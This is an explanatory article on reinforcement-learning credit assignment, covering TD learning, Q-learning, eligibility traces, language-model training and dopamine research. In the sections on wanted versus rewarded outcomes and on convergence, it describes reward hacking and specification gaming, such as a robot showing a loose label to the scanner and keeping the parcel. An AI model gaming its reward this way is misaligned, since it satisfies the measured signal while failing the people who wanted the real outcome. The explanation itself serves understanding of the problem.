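# How Reinforcement Learning Spreads Credit Backward from Reward, and Why the Credited Events Can Differ from the Outcome Wanted

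## Reward, return, value and credit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its situation changes, and from time to time it receives a number, the reward, which is higher when things have gone well by a measure its designer chose. Nobody shows the program the right actions, so it has to discover which ones bring the most reward over time. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list uses that range from playing video games to steering stratospheric balloons. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write software.

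Reward often comes late. A game of checkers has dozens of moves but only one result, and the result alone does not identify the moves that won it. A learner must therefore assign credit for the result to its earlier actions. Assigning that credit correctly is a separate problem from choosing a reward that represents what the designer wanted, and a system can do well on either while failing on the other.

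### A robot in a corridor

For example, suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel down a corridor from cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3, with a scanner at the far end. When the robot leaves cell 3, the scanner registers the parcel and the robot's learning program receives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The designer wants the recipient to have the parcel, but the closest thing the system can measure is whether the scanner registered it.

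The cell the robot occupies is its *state*. Its *action* is either to step forward or to wait in the same cell for one time step. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from cell 1 to the scanner. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there, the setup is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

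The learner's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment until the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If r_t is the reward for the action at time t, then the return from time t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and always steps forward collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The return is 0.9 if it starts in cell 2 and 1 if it starts in cell 3.

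With γ = 1, a robot that wanders for an hour before delivering has the same return as one that walks straight through, so the objective doesn't favor the direct route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so cells 1 and 2 have zero value.

### Value and advantage

Nothing in the corridor is random so far, so a single run determines the return. In most problems, the return differs between runs because the surroundings vary and the policy itself may choose actions at random. The *value* of a state, V(s), is therefore an expected return, the average over everything that might happen when the learner starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the learner takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

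Values in neighboring states constrain one another. The return splits into the next reward and everything after it, G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1}, and averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the learner then lands in state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for the step. The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows. No reward can follow the end of an episode, so the end state has value 0.

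For a robot that always steps forward, each sum has a single term, and the values come out one after another, starting at the scanner:

V(3) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

V(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

These are the true values under that policy, which anyone who knows the layout can calculate. A learner that does not know the layout starts with guesses and corrects them through experience, for instance by moving its guess for one cell toward its guess for the next.

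A value is always defined for a particular policy. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every step and waits whenever it comes up tails. In cell 3, it collects the reward half the time and otherwise stays there for another step, so V(3) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × V(3), which gives V(3) = 0.909. The same method gives the values of the other cells.

| Cell | V if the robot always steps forward | V if it waits half the time |
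|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.609 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.744 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.909 |

The corridor is the same in both columns. Only the robot's habits differ.

The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state, which makes it useful for deciding what to change in those habits. For the coin-tossing robot in cell 3, stepping forward has Q = 1 and waiting has Q = 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818, so their advantages are +0.091 and −0.091. Many training methods use advantages directly, making actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Here, that would make the robot less and less likely to wait. The credit a step gets also depends on the policy it is compared with. For the robot that already steps forward every time, the same forward step in cell 3 has an advantage of exactly 0, because it is no better than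 what that robot does on average.

### The credit assignment problem

Arthur Samuel faced the difficulty of assigning credit before it had a name. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described an IBM 704 program that looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and carried the scores back to the present position, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board. To learn the weights, the program compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it later carried back from further along in the game, and adjusted them according to the difference.

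Samuel found that his program needed a "sense of direction". With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so the program scored a move that finishes the game no higher than a move that wastes time. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move the program carried it back. This is an early form of discounting, and it has the same effect as a γ below 1 has for the dawdling robot.

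Another defect was harder to fix. To keep the weights from fluctuating too much, Samuel had the program ignore any difference in score below a set minimum, so many positions played no part in the learning. Credit went to positions that allowed spectacular moves, when according to Samuel it belonged to earlier positions that had allowed the necessary groundwork. Samuel then let the program compare scores across more moves until the difference was large enough to count. This helped a good deal, but it made the opposite error possible, in which credit goes to positions too early in the sequence. Samuel conceded that nobody had a precise way to assign credit correctly.

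In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked how a learner should distribute credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. A complex task ends in success or failure, but, in a phrase of Minsky's that Pignatelli and colleagues quote, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky thought that splitting the credit evenly, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently. Machines built on that assumption, he thought, are weak at solving problems. His cautionary example was R. M. Friedberg's experiment in automatic programming, in which a machine generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and used each success to make the individual instructions in that program more likely to recur. The machine learned a few extremely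 simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that an instruction has no merit by itself, so credit has to go to groups of instructions that do something together.

Researchers still agree more on the question of credit assignment than on its mathematics. Pignatelli and colleagues collected six modern restatements of the question and found that they all come back to Minsky's, but judged the formal nature of credit poorly understood. They propose treating credit assignment as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. In practice, researchers often use the action value Q as a convenient substitute for influence. But Q predicts what follows an action, so it can be high even when the same return would have followed anyway. In the paper's smallest example, the learner chooses between two actions at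 every state, but the first action alone decides whether it reaches the reward. On a successful run, the later actions also have a high Q, though none of them made any difference. Their advantage is 0, which is closer to the ordinary sense of credit, provided the learner's estimates are accurate.

### Language models as learners

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes language models in the same terms. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. One complete answer is an episode, and the reward comes at the end, when a checker marks the final answer right or wrong. For a model that works as an agent, browsing the web or running code over many turns, it is more natural to count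 each whole response as one action. The state then includes an outside world that the model sees only in part. Zhang puts the length of a single answer at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and above 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely use 100,000 tokens or more, often with only a single reward for success or failure.

Some widely used training methods use something close to the even split that Minsky doubted. GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter answers. In a long agent run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates two questions that this uniform treatment skips: how much credit for the final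 result each action deserves, and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens.

A worked example in *VETTA* (2026) shows credit assigned to both turns and tokens. In a simulated household, an agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp, and succeeded in three turns by going to the desk, picking up the book and using the lamp. The method gave these turns advantages of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875, then adjusted the turn's figure for each token. Within the pickup command, the word "take" gained 0.180 and the word "from" lost 0.695, which still left "from" with a positive total of 1.653. These figures come from one successful run and are outputs of the training method. They do not measure what would have happened had the agent written something else.

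### Wanted, rewarded and credited

The everyday phrase "rewarding good behavior" blurs three different things. The *wanted outcome* is the state of the world the designer is trying to bring about, in this case the recipient having the parcel. The *rewarded event* is whatever triggers the reward signal, in this case the scanner registering the parcel. A *credited event* is a state or action whose estimated value or probability goes up during learning because reward followed it, such as being in cell 2 or stepping forward there.

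The rewarded event can differ from the wanted outcome because someone has to choose a measurable event to trigger the reward, and may choose poorly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behavior that literally meets the stated objective but misses what the designer intended. For example, a robot might show the scanner a loose label and keep the parcel. When the stated objective is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking.

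Learning cannot correct a badly chosen trigger, because the learner has no other information about what is wanted. Samuel's program had no reward as such, but it had a fixed term for being ahead in pieces, which Samuel described as in effect one of the instructions that define the task. Samuel noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces and would get better at losing them with practice.

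An imperfect trigger can also be harmless. Suppose that 7 in 10 scanned parcels reach their recipients, whatever the robot does. Measured by deliveries, the three cells are worth 0.567, 0.63 and 0.7 instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every value shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the robot's actions doesn't change, and training on scans produces the same behavior as training on deliveries. The harm begins when some available action gets a parcel scanned but not delivered, because values based on scans then rank that action too high.

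The credited event can differ from the rewarded event for a different reason, which is how the learner passes reward back. Suppose the robot happened to beep in cell 2 on most of the early runs that ended in a scan. A learner that has only those runs to learn from may come to rate beeping above silence, even though the scanner would have registered the parcel either way. A better reward, such as one given for the recipient's signature instead of the scan, would not prevent this, because the learner would still pass some of that reward back to the beep.

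Accurate credit does not guarantee the delivery either, because the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 are exactly right only about the scanner. Krakovna and colleagues go further and argue that skill at learning can make a poor specification more harmful, because given a slightly wrong objective, a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to satisfy it that a weaker algorithm would miss. The weaker algorithm may then end up closer to what the designer intended.

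## How value moves back one step at a time

Temporal-difference (TD) learning lets the robot learn the corridor's values from its own runs, without knowing the layout. Richard Sutton described the method in 1988, using the example of a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather on each day of the week. Friday's forecast is usually better than Thursday's, so the forecaster can correct Thursday's toward Friday's on Friday, instead of waiting until Saturday to correct all the earlier forecasts.

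TD learning treats neighboring states the same way. When the learner moves from state s_t to state s_{t+1} and receives the reward r_t, it computes the *TD error*:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The first two terms together are the *target*, a new estimate of the return that takes in one more step of experience. The last term is the old estimate. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the old estimate implied, and a negative error means that it turned out worse. The learner then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the target:

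V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α δ_t

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. This version of the method is called TD(0) because each error corrects only the state the learner has just left. The target contains V(s_{t+1}), so the learner updates one estimate using another, which is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping makes the method appealing but also causes most of its problems.

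### The corridor, episode by episode

In this example, the robot always steps forward, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every value starts at 0. In the first episode, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 brings no reward and leads to a cell with value 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so V(1) doesn't change. V(2) doesn't change after the step to cell 3, for the same reason. Leaving cell 3 brings a reward of 1, so the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 and V(3) rises to 0.5.

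The first reward therefore changes only the last cell's value. When the robot took the earlier steps, the cells ahead had no value yet, and TD(0) does not update cells 1 and 2 again until the next episode.

In the second episode, the step from cell 2 into cell 3 still brings no reward, but cell 3 now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(2) rises to 0.225. Cell 1 gains no value until the third episode, when the robot steps from it into cell 2, which by then has a value of 0.225.

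| After episode | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

No reward occurs when cell 2 gets its credit. V(2) rises because the robot arrives in cell 3, which has begun to work as a reward itself.

In these figures, cell 3 is one step from the reward, cell 2 is two steps away and cell 1 is three. After n episodes, the estimate for a cell k steps from the reward equals its true value multiplied by the chance of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For cell 1 after three episodes, the chance of three heads in three tosses is 1/8, so the estimate is 0.81 × 1/8 ≈ 0.10.

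### From states to actions

To choose between stepping forward and waiting, the robot needs values for actions. Two algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, apply the same update to Q(s, a) and differ only in the target. SARSA takes its name from the five things it uses: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the next action. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

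where a′ is the action the learner actually takes in the next state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest-valued action there instead, whether or not the learner takes it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

With either rule, the first reward changes only the value of stepping forward in cell 3. Credit then moves back at most one step per episode, as before.

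The two rules converge to different values when the policy is imperfect. For the robot that waits half the time, SARSA values a forward step in cell 2 at 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818, because the robot may wait in cell 3. Q-learning values the same step at 0.9, as if the robot would always move forward from then on. SARSA is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy the learner follows. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of the best policy from data that another policy produced. This makes it attractive in robotics, where new runs are expensive and old recordings are plentiful.

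### What convergence guarantees

TD(0) provably converges to the true values of the policy when those values are stored in a table with one entry per state. The proof requires that the policy stay fixed and that the learner keep returning to every state. The discount factor must be below 1, or every episode must be certain to end. The step sizes must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

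The last condition matters when outcomes vary. A constant α of 0.5 works in the corridor because nothing there is random. Suppose instead that the scanner misses one parcel in ten and the episode ends anyway. V(3) should then be 0.9, but every scan moves the estimate halfway to 1 and every miss moves it halfway to 0. The estimate never settles and is typically off by about 0.17, according to a variance formula in *RUDDER*, a paper on delayed rewards (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018).

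Q-learning has a similar guarantee. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink as before, its estimates approach the values of the best possible policy, whatever policy gathered the data. SARSA's estimates also approach these values if its policy keeps exploring while gradually shifting toward the actions with the highest estimates.

All of these proofs concern the reward the learner receives. Suppose the robot could end an episode in cell 2 by holding a loose label up to the scanner, for the same reward of 1. Q-learning would converge to 1 for showing the label and 0.9 for carrying the parcel onward. Both values are correct for that reward, so as the estimates become more accurate, the robot more reliably shows the label and keeps the parcel.

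### Errors travel back too

The update that carries value backward also carries errors. Suppose V(3) starts at 2, twice its true value, and the other cells start at 0. Real rewards bring cell 3's estimate down to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 over three episodes. Meanwhile, cell 2 learns from cell 3's inflated estimate, so its own estimate rises past the true value of 0.9 and is 1.125 after the second and third episodes. Cell 1 overshoots last, reaching 0.911 against a true value of 0.81 after the fifth and sixth episodes, when cell 3 is almost right. In a small table, the overestimate moves back through the cells and disappears, because the reward at the end keeps supplying accurate information.

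Q-learning adds its own bias because its target uses the largest of several noisy value estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5 and each estimate is independently off by 0.1, up or down with equal chance. The larger estimate is then 0.6 three quarters of the time, and it averages 0.55. With ten such actions, the largest is 0.6 almost every time. Q-learning passes this inflated value back to the previous state, where taking another maximum may inflate it again.

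A third source of error is the neural network that replaces the table in most real problems, which have too many states to list. Adjusting the network to raise one state's value also changes the values of states that look similar. For example, a second corridor might end at a blank wall, with a last cell that looks exactly like cell 3 to the robot's camera. If the robot visits both cells equally often, the network settles on 0.5 for each, which is too high for the dead end, where no scan ever happens, and too low for cell 3. Bootstrapping then gives 0.45 to the cell before each, even if the network distinguishes those two earlier cells.

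Off-policy learning, bootstrapping and function approximation are especially dangerous together, and researchers call the combination the *deadly triad*. Suppose a network's structure forces its estimate for one state to be w and its estimate for the next state to be 2w. There is no reward anywhere, so both estimates should be 0. If w starts at 1, the step between the states gives an error of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and with α = 0.5 the update raises w to 1.4. This also raises the second estimate to 2.8, so the target moves further away. Ten such updates make w about 29 times as large. A learner that followed its own path would also update the second state, find no reward after it, and bring w back down. A learner that has recordings of only the first step never makes that correction, so w keeps growing.

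Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, recorded this kind of runaway in a simulated humanoid that had to cross a giant maze. The reward was −1 or 0 at every step, so no true value could be above 0. In 14 of 15 training runs with one-step TD, the average estimate eventually exceeded 900.

### Long delays

Moving value back one step per episode is slow when the reward is far away. In a corridor of 100 cells, V(1) stays at 0 for the first 99 episodes. By the coin-toss rule, it reaches half its true value after 199 episodes, or 19,900 updates. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, reaching half takes 1,999 episodes, or about 2 million updates, so ten times the distance takes slightly more than a hundred times as many updates.

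That is the easy case, in which the robot always follows the same path. Arjona-Medina and colleagues studied the general case, in which the sequence of states varies randomly because of the environment or the learner's own exploration. They proved that the number of updates TD needs to correct its estimates then grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Each update passes back only a fraction of the information about the reward, and only to the states the learner happened to visit, so very little remains after many steps. For a single fixed path and a constant step size, they cite an earlier result that the growth is "superquadratic" (faster than the square of the delay), which is still much slower than exponential.

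They also tested the effect on a grid containing a time bomb. The best plan was to go to the bomb, try to defuse it, and then run away. An attempt brought a reward of 1,000 only half the time, and only at the end of the episode, while each step toward the bomb brought a small penalty and each step away from it a small reward. To prefer the bomb, the learner had to carry a large, uncertain, late reward back past many small immediate ones. They lengthened the delay by starting the learner further away. As the delay grew, Q-learning fell exponentially further behind their method, which trains a network to predict the final return and gives the reward early, at the steps where the prediction changes. This happened even though Q-learning had *eligibility traces*, a fading record of recent states that lets one error correct several of them.

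### Whether TD learning scales

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data and larger networks, which have solved many problems in machine learning, also solve this problem. Using only a fixed set of recordings, the learners had to reach goals in simulated robot tasks, such as moving a set of cubes one after another, solving a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The recordings ran to a billion steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount.

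All four standard methods tested failed completely on the hardest cube task. Across the tasks, performance often leveled off well short of full success as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped somewhat on some tasks but solved none of the hard ones.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a simpler task, a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning, using a neural network and one-step targets, with a version whose targets span 64 steps. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the goal.

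This can happen because the TD error measures only whether neighboring estimates agree. Without discounting, as in this experiment, errors of 0.01 in the same direction at each of 4,096 steps add up to an error of about 41 at the far end of the chain, even though each step's TD error is tiny. A low TD error is therefore weak evidence that credit has reached the early states correctly.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step learning might still succeed with a very low learning rate and a much larger network. They claim that it scales poorly, and the fixes they tried support this. Targets that spanned more steps improved results on many tasks with the same networks and data. A method that also had the policy choose intermediate goals was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master all of them.

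Later work has tended to repair one-step TD, sometimes after first trying to replace it. Abraham and colleagues kept the one-step update and added checks based on recorded runs. If a run from cell 1 earned a return of 0.81, the best policy from cell 1 must be worth at least that much, so their method pushes up any estimate below it. It also pushes down later estimates that would make the recorded route better than the best one. On the humanoid maze, one-step TD never succeeded. Multi-step targets succeeded 38.4% of the time at best, with four steps, and 6.1% with 64 steps. Adding the checks to one-step TD raised its success rate to 75.7%. The checks can be wrong in a random world, because a lucky run can earn more than the best policy would on average. But when noise was added to the robot's actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step TD at every noise level.

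*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid the long chain by joining estimates for shorter paths into estimates for longer ones. If a robot can get from A to B in 500 steps and from B to C in 500, it can get from A to C in at most 1,000. In the best case, a path of 1,000 steps needs about 10 rounds of joining instead of 1,000 steps of bootstrapping. But choosing the best B means taking a maximum over many noisy estimates, which inflates the result, as it does in Q-learning. The paper limited this inflation by choosing B only from points along the same recorded run.

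Another fault in the joining method, identified by *GTRL* (2026), is that it converges to the value of the luckiest route in the data. The paper proposes using one-step TD, which averages over the possible next states and is accurate over a single step, and then using the joining rule for longer distances. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) instead orders training so that the learner works out short stretches before the long ones that depend on them. Errors then build up much more slowly, but the values describe only the behavior in the recordings, so a separate procedure has to find better routes.

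These results concern off-policy learning from stored data. The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* points out that most of reinforcement learning's practical successes have come from on-policy methods, which train on new attempts by the current policy. GRPO, for instance, learns no value function and so doesn't use TD learning. The long-chain problem therefore matters most for robots and other systems that have to learn from stored data.

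### Dopamine as a TD error

Some neuroscientists think that animal brains also run a form of TD learning. The idea took hold in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a TD error. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarizes Schultz's experiments. These neurons normally fire four or five times a second, and an unexpected reward made them fire faster. Once an animal had learned that a cue came before the reward, the neurons fired faster after the cue, and the reward produced no extra firing. If the reward then didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

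The trained robot's errors have the same pattern. Suppose the robot sits idle, in a state with a value near 0, until a bell sends it to cell 1 at an unpredictable time. The bell produces an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0 = 0.73. A successful scan is now fully predicted, so it produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, while a failed scan produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1.

*Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that, in a task with several steps, the responses of monkey dopamine neurons closely followed the TD error calculated from the rewards still to come. But a trained animal shows only where the response ends up. TD(0) also predicts that the response moves back gradually from the reward to the cue during learning.

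The evidence on that point is mixed. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual backward shift of dopamine activity in mice. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, accepts that small signals move back in this way in some learning tasks. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* describes another mouse experiment, in which the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks of training to grow. In simple TD models, one system drives both changes, so the two should happen together.

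### Learning backward from the reward

TD learning estimates what will follow a state or cue. A rival theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), holds that the brain instead looks back from the reward. In this model, the brain stores how often a reward was preceded by the cue, and updates that figure only when a reward arrives.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain the difference with a cue that comes before every reward but leads to a reward only 10% of the time. Looking forward, the association is weak, at 10%. Looking back, it is perfect, at 100%. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

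P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If an animal hears the cue 100 times and gets the reward 10 times, always after the cue, the right-hand side is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. The animal can store the fraction of rewards that followed the cue, which is 1 here, and still calculate how likely a reward is when it hears the cue.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this theory, which comes from the same laboratory. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. With 60 seconds between trials, the mice took an average of 94 trials to start licking in response to the tone. With 600 seconds between trials, they took about 9. Total training time hardly changed, because mice with ten times the spacing needed about a tenth as many trials.

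ANCCR explains this by requiring the two parts of the formula, the backward association and the overall rates of cues and rewards, to cover the same stretch of past experience. If rewards come a tenth as often, each one must change the backward association ten times as much. In ordinary TD learning, α doesn't have to depend on the time between rewards. Control groups ruled out several simpler explanations, including the number of trials per day and the time spent in the apparatus. The rule failed at the extreme, where mice trained once an hour needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

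The most direct challenge to the idea that value moves back one step at a time came from an experiment in which mice received the reward on only half the trials. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at the missing reward appeared only after about 107. TD(0) predicts the opposite order. In the corridor, V(3) is already 0.5 after one episode, so a failed scan in the second episode would give an error of −0.5. The bell's error stays at 0 until the fourth episode, because cell 1 is the last to gain value. In ANCCR, a missing reward doesn't count as an event until the association between cue and reward is strong enough, so the dip should come late.

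Jeong and colleagues then tested what makes an animal unlearn a cue. Mice stopped licking when a tone was played without its reward, but they relearned the association within a few trials once the rewards returned, so the memory had evidently survived. Mice that also received rewards after a different tone relearned slowly, as if from scratch. This held even when those rewards came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the original tone. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of these rewards preserved the memory. In standard TD learning, the missing reward causes the unlearning, so models that compete with ANCCR need an added mechanism, usually a hidden context that the animal infers. The versions that Jeong and colleagues examined did not predict the effect of the delayed rewards.

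### The case for TD in the brain

One possible reply is that a dip is hard to detect. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, pointed out that dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have far more room to speed up than to slow down. A weak negative signal could therefore be present for some time before it stands out from the noise. This doesn't fully explain the result of Burke and colleagues, who also measured each response relative to its own eventual size. The cue response had reached 95% of its peak by trial 135, while the dip was only halfway to its full depth at trial 176. However, the comparison included only six mice.

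Stronger support for TD comes from the brain's wiring. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with a flash of light that activated dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward. An odor came before the flash. Over training, the dopamine neurons came to respond to the odor, dipped when the flash did not come, and responded less to a predicted flash. An earlier study had reported otherwise. The effects in the 2025 study were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, which Campbell and colleagues attributed partly to the weak, local stimulation.

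They then looked for the subtraction in the TD error. D1 neurons, a group in the same region, had developed a response to the odor that behaved like a value, in that it grew with training and didn't react to the dopamine release. In untrained mice, they stimulated these neurons directly with seven patterns of light. Dopamine rose when the stimulation started or increased, and fell when it stopped. During steady stimulation it stayed below its normal level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. TD learning with discounting predicts this too. If value holds steady at V and no reward arrives, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. From the size of the effect, Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 found in one earlier study of mice, though another had put it near 0.9.

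Campbell and colleagues showed that the circuit can turn a value-like signal into a TD error, even in animals that have learned nothing. They did not show that the brain learns the value itself by passing it back from moment to moment, and the late dips in Burke and colleagues' mice are evidence against that. Burke and colleagues concede that a modified TD model might fit their data if it learned when to expect the reward only after learning that the cue predicts one. They also found that a TD model approximately fits the spacing results if its step size grows in proportion to the time between rewards. They object that TD theory gives no reason for this adjustment, since TD updates happen at every moment and not only at rewards.

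## Giving credit many steps back at once

TD(0) assigns no value to cell 1 until the third episode, even though the robot passed through cell 1 on its way to the first reward. A learner that stores the route can credit all three cells as soon as the scan happens.

The simplest way is to wait until the episode ends and use the return itself as the target. This is the *Monte Carlo* method:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α [ G_t − V(s_t) ]

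In the corridor's first episode, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 as before, the returns from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the estimates rise from 0 to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. The method doesn't bootstrap, so an error in V(3) cannot spread to V(2). But the learner changes nothing until the episode is over, so the method doesn't work for tasks that never end.

An *n-step return* is a compromise. The learner adds up the real rewards for n steps and then uses its estimate for the state it has reached:

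G_t^(n) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

With n = 1 this is the TD(0) target, and with n as long as the rest of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. With n = 2, the first episode credits cells 3 and 2. Cell 1 gets no credit because its target ends at cell 3, which had no value when the robot arrived there. In a corridor of 100 cells, n = 10 brings the first credit to cell 1 in the tenth episode instead of the hundredth. Longer targets also depend less on the estimate at their far end, because its weight is γ^n, which is 0.9 for one step and 0.35 for ten.

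When the data come from another policy, the n rewards in a target reflect what that policy did. A target meant to measure the best policy then includes the other policy's mistakes, and a longer target can include more of them. This may be part of why four-step targets did so much better than 64-step targets on Abraham and colleagues' humanoid maze.

### Eligibility traces

An n-step learner has to store its last n states and wait n steps before each update. TD(λ), which Sutton described in the same 1988 paper as TD(0), avoids both by keeping an *eligibility trace*, a number z(s) for every state that records how recently and how often the learner was there. At each step, the learner makes three updates, in this order:

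z(s) ← γλ z(s), for every state s

z(s_t) ← z(s_t) + 1, for the current state only

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ_t z(s), for every state s

Here δ_t is the same TD error as before. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the traces fade. With λ = 0, only the current state has a trace, and the method is TD(0).

With λ = 0.8, each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per step. In the corridor's first episode, the error is 0 on the first two steps, so the estimates don't change. The scan then produces an error of 1, when the trace is 1 for cell 3, 0.72 for cell 2 and 0.72² ≈ 0.52 for cell 1. Multiplying these traces by α gives the new estimates.

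| Estimates after the first episode | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| λ = 1 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

After the second episode, V(1) is 0.45 with λ = 0.8, which is more than TD(0) reaches in five episodes. With λ = 1, the traces shrink only by a factor of γ at each step, the same factor that discounts a delayed reward, so the first episode gives the Monte Carlo result.

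We can also calculate the same credit by looking forward from each state. TD(λ) then moves V(s_t) toward the *λ-return*, a weighted average of all the n-step returns, where the n-step return has weight (1 − λ)λ^{n−1}. For cell 1 and λ = 0.8, the one-step return has weight 0.2 and the two-step return 0.16. The remaining 0.64 goes to the full return, because every return of three or more steps reaches the end of the episode. Only the full return is above zero in the first episode, so V(1) rises to 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.26, as in the table. The two calculations match exactly only if the estimates stay fixed during the episode.

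### What λ trades

A target is *biased* if its average differs from the true value. Its *variance* measures how much it changes from one episode to the next. Raising λ reduces the bias from poor estimates but increases the variance.

To see both effects, suppose again that the scanner misses one parcel in ten and the episode ends anyway. The true value of cell 1 is then 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Early in training, when all the estimates are 0, the TD(0) target for cell 1 is 0, which is far too low, while the Monte Carlo target is right on average. Late in training, when the estimates are correct, the TD(0) target is always 0.729, while the Monte Carlo target is 0.81 after a scan and 0 after a miss.

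| λ | Average target for cell 1 when all estimates are 0 | Standard deviation of the target when all estimates are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

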